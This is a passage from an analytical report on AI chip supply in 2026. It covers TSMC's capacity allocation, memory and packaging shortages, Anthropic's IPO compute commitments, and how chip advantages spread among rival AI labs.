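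Forethought makes a bolder case. In its fastest scenario, the software loop runs for months and produces AI good enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building fabs. It even considers chips made in a day. It offers fruit flies as a proof of concept, since they can double in number, and so produce new brains, within days. But it admits that a fly's brain can't run many different programs as a computer chip can. The example shows that nature can build a small computer quickly, but it gives very little insight into how to speed up the hundreds of steps in a silicon fab.

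Wei is the best-placed sceptic, and repeatedly tells investors that there are "no shortcuts". He usually says this when asked about competitors, including Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips. TSMC benefits if investors and customers believe that nobody can catch up quickly, so its time estimates may be too long. TSMC has also taken some shortcuts itself. It has brought forward its second Arizona fab, and it is converting machines from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production instead of waiting for new buildings.

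The historical evidence better supports the sceptics. Computers and factory automation have kept improving, yet masks and wafers now take longer to make, and new nodes take longer to arrive. TSMC used to introduce a major node every two years, but it started 2-nanometre production three years after 3-nanometre. The industry has mostly used its improvements to make more complicated chips rather than to deliver them faster. A lab in a hurry could use an older process with fewer steps, but its chips would do less work per watt.

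Even far better AI would face delays that have little to do with planning. Foundries would still have to lay down each chip's layers in order. Chips and machines would still need long tests to expose faults that appear only over time, and concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength. AI might invent processes with fewer steps or materials that set faster, but a foundry would then have to develop, test and install them, which is the slowest route.

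A lab with excellent AI and favoured treatment from a foundry might cut the time after tape-out from 24 months to about 12. It would need a good first sample in four months, no corrections to the design, and an eight-month ramp-up on an existing process. If design took nine months, performance in the example would then grow by 49% a year, or double about every 21 months. Going much faster would require changing how fabs work, and for the first few years the lab would still have to wait for existing fabs to make its chips.

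## Who gets scarce foundry capacity

A lab that cut the wait after tape-out to a year would still have to share the fabs with every other chip company, and TSMC can't make enough advanced chips for all of them. How much compute a new design adds depends on what TSMC and the memory makers have agreed to sell, often long before the design is finished.

### How a foundry divides its output

A fab takes years to build, so a foundry can't wait for firm orders before starting one. It asks customers how many wafers they expect to need, then decides how many machines to buy. TSMC (2026) said its board approved $29.4 billion in August for "long-term capacity plans based on market demand forecasts". As production gets closer, customers turn their forecasts into reservations, then into orders for a specific number of wafers a month.

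Customers have a reason to exaggerate how many wafers they need. A company that needs 5,000 and expects to get half of what it asks for will ask for 10,000. If a foundry believed every request, it would build fabs that later stood idle, so it wants some proof that the customer is serious. In a long-term agreement, the customer promises to buy a minimum number of wafers. With a prepayment, the customer gives the foundry money to spend on machines, and may lose that money if it doesn't take the wafers. Both arrangements favour companies with plenty of cash and predictable sales.

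A foundry also looks at a customer's history. It knows how accurate an existing customer's forecasts have been and how well its designs tend to yield, but a lab making its first chip has no such record. TSMC also checks with its customers' customers, which is partly why C.C. Wei talks to the cloud companies that buy AI chips. A lab can work with an established chip company that has a better reputation, such as Broadcom, and it can book capacity early. OpenAI had secured capacity at TSMC by October 2024, more than a year before Jalapeño's tape-out.

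TSMC has good reasons not to sell all its capacity to its fastest-growing customer. A lab that bought most of TSMC's advanced wafers could demand lower prices, and if it ran out of money, TSMC would be left with empty fabs. The customers TSMC turned away would take their designs to Samsung or Intel and help those companies improve. TSMC's promise not to favour any customer is also a large part of its appeal.

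### Why a good design isn't enough

A chip also needs a slot on a packaging line and several stacks of HBM. A lab can build only as many chips as its scarcest input allows:

chips = the smallest of (working dies, packaging slots, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose a lab designs a chip that is twice as fast as its existing chips and needs eight HBM stacks. It has reserved enough wafers for 100,000 dies, enough packaging for 60,000 chips, and 320,000 HBM stacks. It has only enough memory to build 40,000 chips, so more wafers wouldn't help. If it already runs a million of the older chips, the new ones raise its total compute by 8%.

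A design can partly make up for this by using less of whatever is scarce. If the lab's engineers got the same speed from six stacks instead of eight, the same memory would be enough for 53,000 chips. The savings that OpenAI's models made in Jalapeño's arithmetic units would help most when wafers are scarce. Smaller units can mean smaller dies, so that more fit on each wafer, but they wouldn't ease a shortage of HBM.

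### The shortage in late 2026

All the main inputs are short at the moment.

| Input | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 160,000–175,000 a month in the second quarter, less than customers want | Commercial Times |
| 2-nanometre wafers | Target of 120,000 a month by the end of the year, also short | Le Comptoir du Hardware, DIGITIMES |
| CoWoS packaging | Short in the third quarter | DIGITIMES |
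| HBM | Three main makers, all expanding | Anthropic |

The 3-nanometre figures come from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as cited in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). Sohail also reported that TSMC would raise its 3-nanometre prices by 15%.

TSMC doesn't publish how much capacity each customer gets, so the best evidence is what suppliers tell reporters. Monica Chen writes in the trade publication DIGITIMES (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026) that Nvidia and Apple still dominate both the advanced processes and the packaging. Amazon has been sending more AI chips to manufacture, and TSMC has given Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, more 3-nanometre capacity. So a large customer with new designs can increase its share within a year or so, even during a shortage.

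Google's share is harder to see because Broadcom helps design and supply its TPUs. OpenAI also gets Jalapeño through Broadcom, so the two rivals both depend on how much capacity Broadcom can get.

TSMC is spending heavily to catch up. Its board approved $31.3 billion for expansion in May (Washinmura, *TSMC: Board of Directors' Resolutions*, 2026), $29.4 billion in August and $40.9 billion in November. That is over $100 billion in six months, but very little of it will produce wafers before 2028.

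Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* describes TSMC as a brake on the whole AI industry and notes that the big cloud companies all say demand exceeds supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon earns money from new capacity as fast as it can add it. TSMC can reply that it would be left with the fabs if demand fell. Both are probably right. A careful foundry will disagree with a very optimistic AI industry about how many fabs the world needs, and TSMC decides how many it builds.

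The memory shortage may be worse, because AI companies compete for memory with the makers of phones and computers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of all memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for 900,000 memory wafers a month. *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 TSMC was considering making memory itself, at Nvidia's request.

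### What Anthropic tells its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to describe its main risks in such a filing, so the document gives an unusually frank account of how a leading lab gets its chips. Anthropic says some of the problems it lists have already happened, though lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

The fullest extract from Anthropic's IPO prospectus is a Chinese translation by 鲍, in *Anthropic IPO招股书八大看点*. In it, Anthropic tells investors that most of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, where earthquakes, typhoons or political tension could interrupt it. It says TSMC sometimes can't meet demand, so Anthropic can't always get enough chips in time. It also says it can't be sure of getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), particularly if large customers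 or competitors get exclusive supply deals or reserve nearly all of a manufacturer's capacity.

That last warning describes how one lab could use the supply chain against another. The richer lab could reserve so much memory that its rivals couldn't finish their chips, even if its own chip were no better.

Anthropic mostly rents its compute, so other companies do much of the queuing for it. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion if chip leases are included. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险* (2026), a Chinese report, lists the largest deals:

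| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | Five-year lease |
| SpaceX | $121 billion | Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice |
| Google | $114 billion | To 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | To 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | To 2033 |

Except for the SpaceX deal, Anthropic has to pay these sums whether or not it uses the computers. It says it accepts such terms because even a brief shortage of compute could make it fall behind quickly. The commitments also help to get chips made, because a cloud company with a guaranteed customer can safely place larger orders with Nvidia or Broadcom, which can then reserve more wafers.

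By the time the shares went on sale in November, the total had reached about $895 billion, according to Patience, an analyst at Futurum Group. Some of it may never pay for computers. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, missed a deadline on a $34.9 billion contract, and Nscale still has to find financing for up to another $44.6 billion. Those two deals make up about 9% of the total.

Patience also reports a survey in which 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said rate limits or other caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Limits depend on prices and popularity as well as chips, so the survey measures compute only indirectly, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and its supply of chips couldn't grow nearly that fast.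 Google, which has been ordering its own chips for a decade, seems to have the least trouble.

### TSMC buys shares in two labs

On 10 November TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nine days later a TSMC subsidiary bought 6.02 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, the price the public paid, according to 钛媒体's *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*. The OpenAI investment is in preferred stock. TSMC had rarely bought large stakes even in its direct customers, and these two companies mostly rent computers from its customers' customers.

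In an interview that Parekh quotes, Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, described the aim as a "reinforcing loop" that would build a bigger and healthier ecosystem. This is a financial loop in which TSMC helps the labs grow and they order more chips.

TSMC's stakes are too small to give it much reason to favour either lab. It owns 0.03% of Anthropic, according to webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic, acquires 0.03% stake* (2026). If TSMC gave Anthropic enough extra wafers to raise the lab's value by $100 billion, its stake would gain about $30 million, roughly what it earns from selling 1,300 advanced wafers to any customer. The whole investment equals about two days of TSMC's profit. TSMC also offered both labs the same amount, which avoided an obvious sign of favouritism between them but left out their smaller competitors.

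Other suppliers have invested more. Seven technology companies, including TSMC, Nvidia and Microsoft, planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private sale alongside the public one, with about $10 billion coming from Nvidia, according to 三立新聞網's *【美股盤前】Anthropic招股文件出包！最快今路演 私募陣容驚見台積電* (2026). The memory makers are a more direct threat to neutrality. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined an earlier funding round, and Anthropic said the aim was to secure supplies of memory and logic chips, according to Tech Jack Solutions. But none of them has promised to supply only Anthropic, and Samsung and SK Hynix also have agreements with OpenAI.

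So far, suppliers are investing in several labs and selling to all of them. A large stake in a single lab, combined with a promise of priority, would be much stronger evidence that a supplier favored that lab.

### Whether sharing keeps the labs level

A shared supplier holds back the lab with the best chip if that lab starts with little capacity. Suppose two established labs each have 10,000 wafers a month, and a newcomer with 1,000 designs a chip that does twice as much work per wafer. The newcomer still gets only a fifth as much compute from its wafers as each of the others. It could need years to build up its orders, which would give the others time to improve their own chips.

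Scarcity can help a lab that already has a large reservation. If such a lab designs a chip that does 50% more work per wafer, it gets 50% more new compute from the same 10,000 wafers. In a normal market, a rival could match that by buying 5,000 more wafers of the older chip, but during a shortage those wafers aren't for sale. Scarcity makes it harder to turn a good design into large numbers of chips, but also harder for rivals to match a good design by buying more wafers.

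Allocating capacity by customer history tends to preserve existing differences. If a foundry expands by 30% a year and gives every customer 30% more, a lab that starts with five times as many wafers as its rival will still have five times as many in ten years. That alone wouldn't increase the larger lab's lead, but the lab would keep the whole benefit of any improvement in its designs.

It also matters who reserves the capacity. Nvidia's large share of TSMC's output probably makes the labs more equal, since Nvidia sells to all of them. Wafers that Google reserves for TPUs are more likely to give one lab an advantage, because Google develops leading AI models and could keep the chips, though it currently rents many of them to Anthropic. Of the leading labs, Google is probably the best placed to benefit from a chip design improvement that it kept to itself, because it has a mature chip, a long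 record with suppliers and the money to make large commitments. OpenAI has all three to a lesser degree, and Anthropic would be starting almost from nothing.

### Four ways to get more chips

A lab without enough capacity could try to outbid its rivals, use another foundry, build its own fab, or ask a government for help.

| Route | Rough cost | Time to large volumes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
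| Outbid rivals at TSMC | About $5 billion a year extra for a tenth of 3-nanometre output at double the price | One to two years for a new chip | TSMC's other customers |
| Samsung or Intel | A new layout, and probably more wafers for each working chip | Two years or more | Yields and limited capacity |
| Own fab | Tens of billions of dollars | At least three to five years | Manufacturing know-how |
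| Government priority | Low for the lab, high for those it displaces | Months for chips already in production | Politics, and fabs in other countries |

#### Outbidding rivals

Wafers are cheap compared with the chips that companies make from them. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $40 billion. Its 3-nanometre family supplied 30% of wafer revenue, which comes to at most $12 billion. If TSMC made around 500,000 of these wafers in the quarter, each brought in about $24,000. A wafer might yield 40 working dies as large as Jalapeño's, which puts the wafer cost at about $600 per die. Nvidia's best AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

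Paying double for wafers would therefore barely raise a lab's cost for a finished system. A tenth of TSMC's 3-nanometre output costs at most $4.8 billion a year at current prices, so paying double would add at most another $4.8 billion. That share would supply about 700,000 large dies a month. At Jalapeño's power consumption, a year's worth of those dies would need 10.5 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install by 2029. A lab would run out of packaging, memory or electricity long before it had bought most of TSMC's wafers.

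Labs can afford that much. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and raised another $81 billion in November. Its compute bills over the next year come to about $70 billion, which leaves far more than $4.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concludes from Anthropic's deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because investors will lend against a lab's long-term commitments if suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk.

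TSMC doesn't auction its capacity. If it did, it would have raised 3-nanometre prices until the queue disappeared, and a 15% increase has not come close to doing that. It could earn more this year by selling to the highest bidder, but it would lose the trust of customers it expects to serve for decades. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also match almost any bid. A lab that offers a high price is therefore more likely to get some of the new capacity than to take wafers from Apple or Nvidia.

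A lab with much better AI might have something more attractive to offer. If its AI helped TSMC get 20% more working chips from the same 3-nanometre fabs, that would be like adding 35,000 wafers a month. The lab could ask for half of the increase, and every other customer would still be better off. This seems the most plausible way for a software lead to become a hardware lead quickly, because nobody has to build anything or give anything up. But the gains would have to be far larger than the 1% or 2% that AI has brought to TSMC's fabs so far, and TSMC would have to agree that the gains came from that lab's AI.

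#### Samsung and Intel

Anthropic seems to be trying this route. The Information first reported its talks with Samsung in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. By August, Samsung was reportedly the manufacturer of an inference chip that Anthropic is helping to design (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). Samsung is an obvious choice for a latecomer because it has room for new customers at its most advanced process and also makes HBM, so one negotiation could cover both chip manufacturing and memory.

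Yield is the main worry. Sohail puts it at 60% for Samsung's 2-nanometre process and says AI companies see Samsung as a backup at best. He doesn't say what size of chip the figure refers to, and yield drops sharply as chips get larger. Suppose 60% of chips work at 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor. A chip eight times as large works only if all eight such areas are free of defects. If defects fall at random, the chance of that is 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or less than 2%.

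Chip designers can cope with this by including spare circuits, so that a die with a few defects can still be sold, and by joining several small dies into one unit. Eight small dies, each tested before packaging, would still have a yield of about 60%. A design made for Samsung would therefore probably look quite different from one made for TSMC, and would need more packaging.

If AI cut the work of redoing a layout for another foundry from a year to a month, a lab could produce the same architecture at two foundries and use whatever spare capacity either had. Even then, large volumes from the new foundry would be about two years away.

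Samsung's size is another limit. Its foundry revenue in 2025 was about a tenth of TSMC's, and other customers are also interested in Samsung. Forkast reports that Tesla is pursuing its 2-nanometre process.

Intel has modern fabs and its own advanced packaging, but has made few leading chips for other companies. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing its 14A process if it couldn't find a major outside customer. So a lab with a large order would have much more influence over Intel than over TSMC, and might be able to reserve a whole fab. But it would be risking its supply of compute on a foundry with a short record. For a lab in a close race, even a one-year delay could outweigh the benefit of the extra chips.

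#### A lab with its own fab

Elon Musk has gone furthest in this direction. In November 2025 he told Tesla's shareholders that the company might have to build a "terafab", because its suppliers couldn't make enough chips even in the best case. He spoke of starting with at least 100,000 wafers a month, close to what TSMC hopes to reach with its whole 2-nanometre process by the end of 2026. The plan matters to the race between AI labs because Musk also controls one, which is now part of SpaceX.

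If building had begun on the day of that speech and taken the three to five years TSMC usually needs, full output would come between late 2028 and late 2030. TSMC can keep to that timetable because it already has a working process, trained engineers and long relationships with its toolmakers. A newcomer has to develop or license a process, and Samsung's experience suggests that even a company with decades of practice can struggle with yields.

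The largest AI companies could afford to build their own chip plants. TSMC expects to spend about $28.6 billion on three more 2-nanometre plants, according to Sohail. Developing the process would cost billions more, and the companies would have to spend the money years before they got any chips.

Owning a successful fab is the only route to a supply of chips that rivals can't bid for. The fab would still need ASML's machines and another company's HBM, and its owner might prefer to sell some of the output. SpaceX already rents computers to Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI, under the $121 billion deal. A new fab is too slow for a race that could be decided in two or three years, but it would matter much more if the race lasted a decade.

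#### Government direction

A government can order a chipmaker to serve a particular customer first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American president can require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of others. The US could use this power at TSMC's factories in Arizona, for which TSMC's board approved up to $20 billion of further investment in May. But the first 3-nanometre fab there won't reach volume production until the second half of 2027, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from Asia.

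The US has less direct power over fabs in Taiwan, but it has shown that it can keep a customer out of them. In 2020 it barred foundries that used American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying it within months. TSMC's other customers took over the capacity. A similar rule could cut off a lab's foreign rivals, but it would also free capacity for all of the lab's domestic rivals.

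Taiwan's government is TSMC's largest shareholder. Its development fund holds 1.65 billion shares, or about 6% of the company (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion*). The government has tried to influence allocation before. When carmakers ran short of chips in early 2021, Germany, Japan and the US asked Taiwan for help. Taiwan's economy ministry passed on the request without ordering TSMC to comply, and TSMC agreed to give car chips priority if it could increase its output. It didn't promise to take chips away from other customers.

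A lab can't count on its government's favour. In February 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect barred it from federal contracts, as 凤凰网 reported. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court. A government that gave one lab priority would probably want a say in how the lab used its chips, so the lab might have to accept a much more powerful overseer to outrun its rivals.

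Of the four routes, government direction could reallocate existing output fastest, because wafers already in production could go to a different buyer within months if both buyers used the same chip. Merchant chips such as Nvidia's are more likely to meet that condition. Production of a custom chip that only one lab can use has to start from the beginning, even if the order is urgent.

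## Which chip improvements reach rivals

Whether a chip improvement reaches a lab's rivals depends mostly on who develops it. Chip suppliers usually earn more by selling to many customers, while a lab may gain more by keeping a design to itself.

| Improvement | Who makes it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Better process node | TSMC, Samsung or Intel, using ASML's machines | Any customer that can pay and get capacity |
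| Better merchant chip | Nvidia or AMD | Every lab |
| Better design software | Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens | Any chip company that buys a licence |
| Better custom chip | A lab, usually with a partner such as Broadcom | Its owner, unless the owner sells or rents it |

Suppliers' improvements reach rival labs quickly. Apple sold the first phones with TSMC's 3-nanometre chips in September 2023. Phones with 3-nanometre chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek followed about a year later, partly because those companies waited for a cheaper version of the process. OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both use the 3-nanometre family, so neither has much of an advantage in its transistors. Nvidia ships each new generation to several large customers at about the same time, and how long a lab waits depends on its place in the queue. Synopsys planned to put its Autopilot design agents on general sale about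 three months after presenting them.

A custom chip starts out private. But a rival may be able to buy it, hire the people who designed it, or develop something just as good.

### What a foundry keeps secret

Foundries don't pass one customer's design to another, even when the same fabs make both customers' chips. Before TSMC shares the details of a manufacturing process, it and the customer sign a non-disclosure agreement that protects both sides' secrets. The customer later sends TSMC a file containing the shapes on every layer of the chip.

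TSMC needs the shapes in a chip's layout to make the masks, and with enough effort it could work out the circuit from them. But it doesn't normally receive the original circuit description, the tests or the software that runs on the chip. Without those, a copy would be very hard to modify or use. TSMC also has little reason to cheat, since it could lose some of its largest customers if a leak were proven.

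Secrets do sometimes get out. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. The case did not concern a customer's chip, though.

What customers do share is the foundry's knowledge of its own process. TSMC gives each of them a design kit, which contains:

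- design rules, such as how thin a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one
- models that predict how the transistors will behave
- libraries of standard cells.

If a lab's engineers showed TSMC that a tighter spacing was safe, TSMC might include the new rule in the next design kit it gives all its customers, unless the lab's contract prevented it.

Customers also share the benefits of yield learning, which is the work of finding and removing the causes of defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

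yield = e<sup>−(defects per square centimetre × die area)</sup>

If a new process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield for a die of eight square centimetres, about the size of Jalapeño's main die, is 20%. If TSMC halves the defects while making chips for its first customers, the yield rises to 45%. A lab that arrives a year late then gets more than twice as many perfect dies from each wafer as those customers did at the start, and they have paid for most of the improvement.

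### Broadcom works for several labs

Broadcom has more opportunities than TSMC to carry ideas between labs, because it helps design their chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, and Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that TSMC can manufacture. Broadcom also supplies the packaging, the power management and the circuits that send data between chips at high speed. It does the same kind of work for OpenAI, and Google has extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

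Broadcom may now be doing this for Anthropic too. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that Broadcom is designing a chip for Anthropic and that Samsung will make about 200,000 of them in a first run on its 2-nanometre process. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* also names Samsung, but the Hungarian report's other details are doubtful. It lists the chip at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 1,300 watts, or about three trillion operations a second per watt. Jalapeño does about three times as much per watt on an older process, even after we halve its figure to allow for a difference in number formats.

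Broadcom can most easily share with other customers the parts of a chip design that it owns. If it develops a faster connection for Google's next TPU, it can offer the same connection to OpenAI, probably in time for the next chip generation. It presumably can't reuse Google's arithmetic circuits, because Google owns them. But Broadcom's engineers will remember which approaches failed, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice if the engineers used that knowledge for another customer.

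Broadcom also has a financial interest in keeping several labs in the race. Analysts at the bank Mizuho expected it to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom is also lending Anthropic money to rent its chips, through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If OpenAI or Google used a Broadcom-built chip to drive Anthropic out of business, Broadcom could lose a great deal.

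### Google sells its best chip to competitors

Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and first rented them to outside customers in 2018. In July 2026 it told investors that it had started selling them as hardware, though it still kept most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). TPUs now run AI models in production at Meta, which competes with Google in AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). Oracle plans to offer them on its cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*).

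OpenAI may be the next lab to use Google's chips. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported the plan, citing a person familiar with it. The terms aren't known, and both companies declined to comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026). But Parekh notes that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on optimising its frontier models for both training and inference on TPUs. If the deal goes ahead, it could let OpenAI train models on a competitor's custom chip.

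Anthropic depends on TPUs far more. Its five-year Broadcom lease is for TPU systems, and it expects to spend another $125–150 billion on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. Parekh adds these to Anthropic's Google Cloud deal and gets about $400 billion, or half of the company's compute commitments. However, the filing doesn't specify how much of the cloud deal is for TPUs.

Google is the lab best placed to keep a hardware advantage, but it has chosen to sell much of it. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in October that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue, which had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter. When chips are scarce, selling TPUs to Anthropic leaves Google with fewer to train Gemini.

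Google keeps some of the advantage because it charges its customers a profit margin. If a TPU cost Google $10,000 and Anthropic paid $20,000, Google would get twice as many for the same money. Customers also have to adapt their software. Anthropic told investors that its system for dividing work among TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). New customers may have less to adapt, because Google's latest tools run most models written in PyTorch, the framework Meta created, without a rewrite.

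Google could also stop selling its TPUs to rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. If Google thought its next TPU would give it a decisive lead, it could keep that chip for itself and supply existing customers with older ones, where their contracts allowed it. Its willingness to sell shows that it currently values the revenue more than the advantage it gives up.

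### People, papers and teardowns

A lab that can't buy a chip can try to learn how it works. Richard Ho worked on Google's TPUs before he took charge of OpenAI's chip team, which includes other TPU veterans. California, where most of these companies are based, enforces almost no agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Engineers can take their experience to a new employer but not their old employer's documents, though some people take those anyway. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers.

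Turning chip-design experience into computing capacity takes years. OpenAI will have taken more than three years to go from hiring its first chip staff to producing its first chip in large volumes. Manufacturing knowledge takes a similar time to reach rivals. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, joined Samsung in 2011, and Samsung began mass production of its 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, ahead of TSMC's comparable process. After production had begun, a Taiwanese court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

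Companies also publish some of what they know, to attract engineers and customers. Google published details of its first TPU in 2017, two years after it began using the chip, and of the fourth generation in 2023, three years after it began using that one. OpenAI presented Jalapeño at a conference before installing it in a data centre. But companies choose what to reveal, so a competitor could learn how Jalapeño arranges its memory without learning how the compiler uses it.

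OpenAI's methods for developing chips may spread sooner than its circuit designs. Roach reports that other companies have already asked OpenAI how it halved the usual development time. A team partway through designing a chip could adopt the same methods within months.

In a teardown, analysts open a chip, photograph its layers under a microscope, and measure the main blocks. A rival can learn from this which process and memory the chip uses and roughly how much space each function takes up. American law lets a company study a competitor's chip and use what it learns in an original design, but not copy the layout. Merchant chips are easy to obtain for a teardown, but a custom chip that never leaves its owner's data centres is much harder to get.

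| Channel | What a rival gets | Rough delay before it has the benefit in volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant chip | The whole chip | Months | Place in the supplier's queue |
| New process node | Better transistors | About a year after the first customer | Apple's 3-nanometre chips |
| TPU purchase or rental | The whole chip | Three years at first, perhaps a year or less now | Google's first rentals; Oracle's plan |
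| Shared design partner | Better connections and packaging | One to three years | Estimate, one chip generation |
| Staff moves | Experience | Three to four years | OpenAI, Samsung |
| Conference paper | Ideas | About three years after publication | Nine months of design, two years to volume |
| Teardown | Measurements | About three years after getting a sample | The same |

Buying a finished chip is much faster than copying its design, because the buyer avoids the design work and most of the wait for manufacturing. If nobody will sell the chip, its owner could have a lead of about three years over any rival that has to copy it, and longer if the rival learns of the design late. The owner will keep improving its chips during that time, so a rival that only copies will always be behind.

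### What Microsoft would get from Jalapeño

OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño to others. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips that he can't imagine when it could sell any. OpenAI could change its mind if it had chips to spare, much as Google did with TPUs. OpenAI says the chip is flexible enough to run any language model, so other labs could probably use it. SiliconANGLE has suggested that OpenAI could sell complete Jalapeño systems to businesses.

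Reports that Microsoft will buy 40% of the chips are mainly about how OpenAI would pay for them, so they contradict Ho less than they seem to. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced ten gigawatts of custom chips in October 2025, they hadn't settled how to fund them, The Information later reported. The first phase costs about $18 billion. Broadcom refused to finance production unless Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*.

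Broadcom wanted a customer that was certain to be able to pay. If the $18 billion is all for chips, Microsoft's share is about $7 billion. Sachin Katti, a manager at OpenAI, complained in an internal message that depending on Microsoft was "financially unattractive", and noted that the arrangement would cover only the first chip. Microsoft had not yet agreed. By June, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* listed Microsoft as the expected buyer, but attributed the 40% to Broadcom's reported demand. In OpenAI's announcement, Broadcom's chief executive said only that the chips would go into data centres "with Microsoft and other partners".

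Microsoft would most likely own some of the chips and rent them back to OpenAI. That would fit Ho's statement and explain Katti's complaint, since Microsoft would expect to profit from the rent. OpenAI would still get all the computing. If Microsoft instead used the chips for its own services, OpenAI would lose up to 40% of the first generation's output to a company that also develops AI models.

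Microsoft's rights to the design may matter more than its purchase. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's chip work, and that it wanted to build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI first and then extend them. The two companies may have changed the terms since then, but if the rights still apply, Microsoft's own chip team can study Jalapeño's design without a teardown. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it has less reason than Google or Anthropic to use the design against OpenAI, although it also rents computers to Anthropic.

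### Rivals with their own chip teams

A rival doesn't have to copy a good chip if it can design its own. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already design their own chips, with help from experienced partners such as Broadcom and Marvell (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name*).

Anthropic is catching up. In early July 2026 it had not yet committed to a chip design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). By August it planned to develop the chip alongside its future models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was hiring chip designers and verification experts. It also planned to build simulations in which its model, Claude, could learn to check new designs. By November it was telling investors about Claude's chip design skills, according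 to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

If Anthropic takes as long as OpenAI did, it will get most of its first chips in the second half of 2029. In the meantime it can buy the best chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD will sell it. A lab's private chip therefore gives it an advantage over rivals only if it beats the best chip on the market, which is much harder than beating a rival's own chip.

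Rivals can cancel most of a lab's advantage by improving their own chips. Suppose lab A makes each generation of its chip 50% better than the last, and lab B improves its own by 40%. After three generations, A's chip is 3.4 times as good as its original and B's is 2.7 times as good, so A has gained only 23% on B. If B had improved by just 10% per generation, A would have gained about 150%. A large hardware advantage therefore requires A's designers, human or AI, to be far better than everyone else's.

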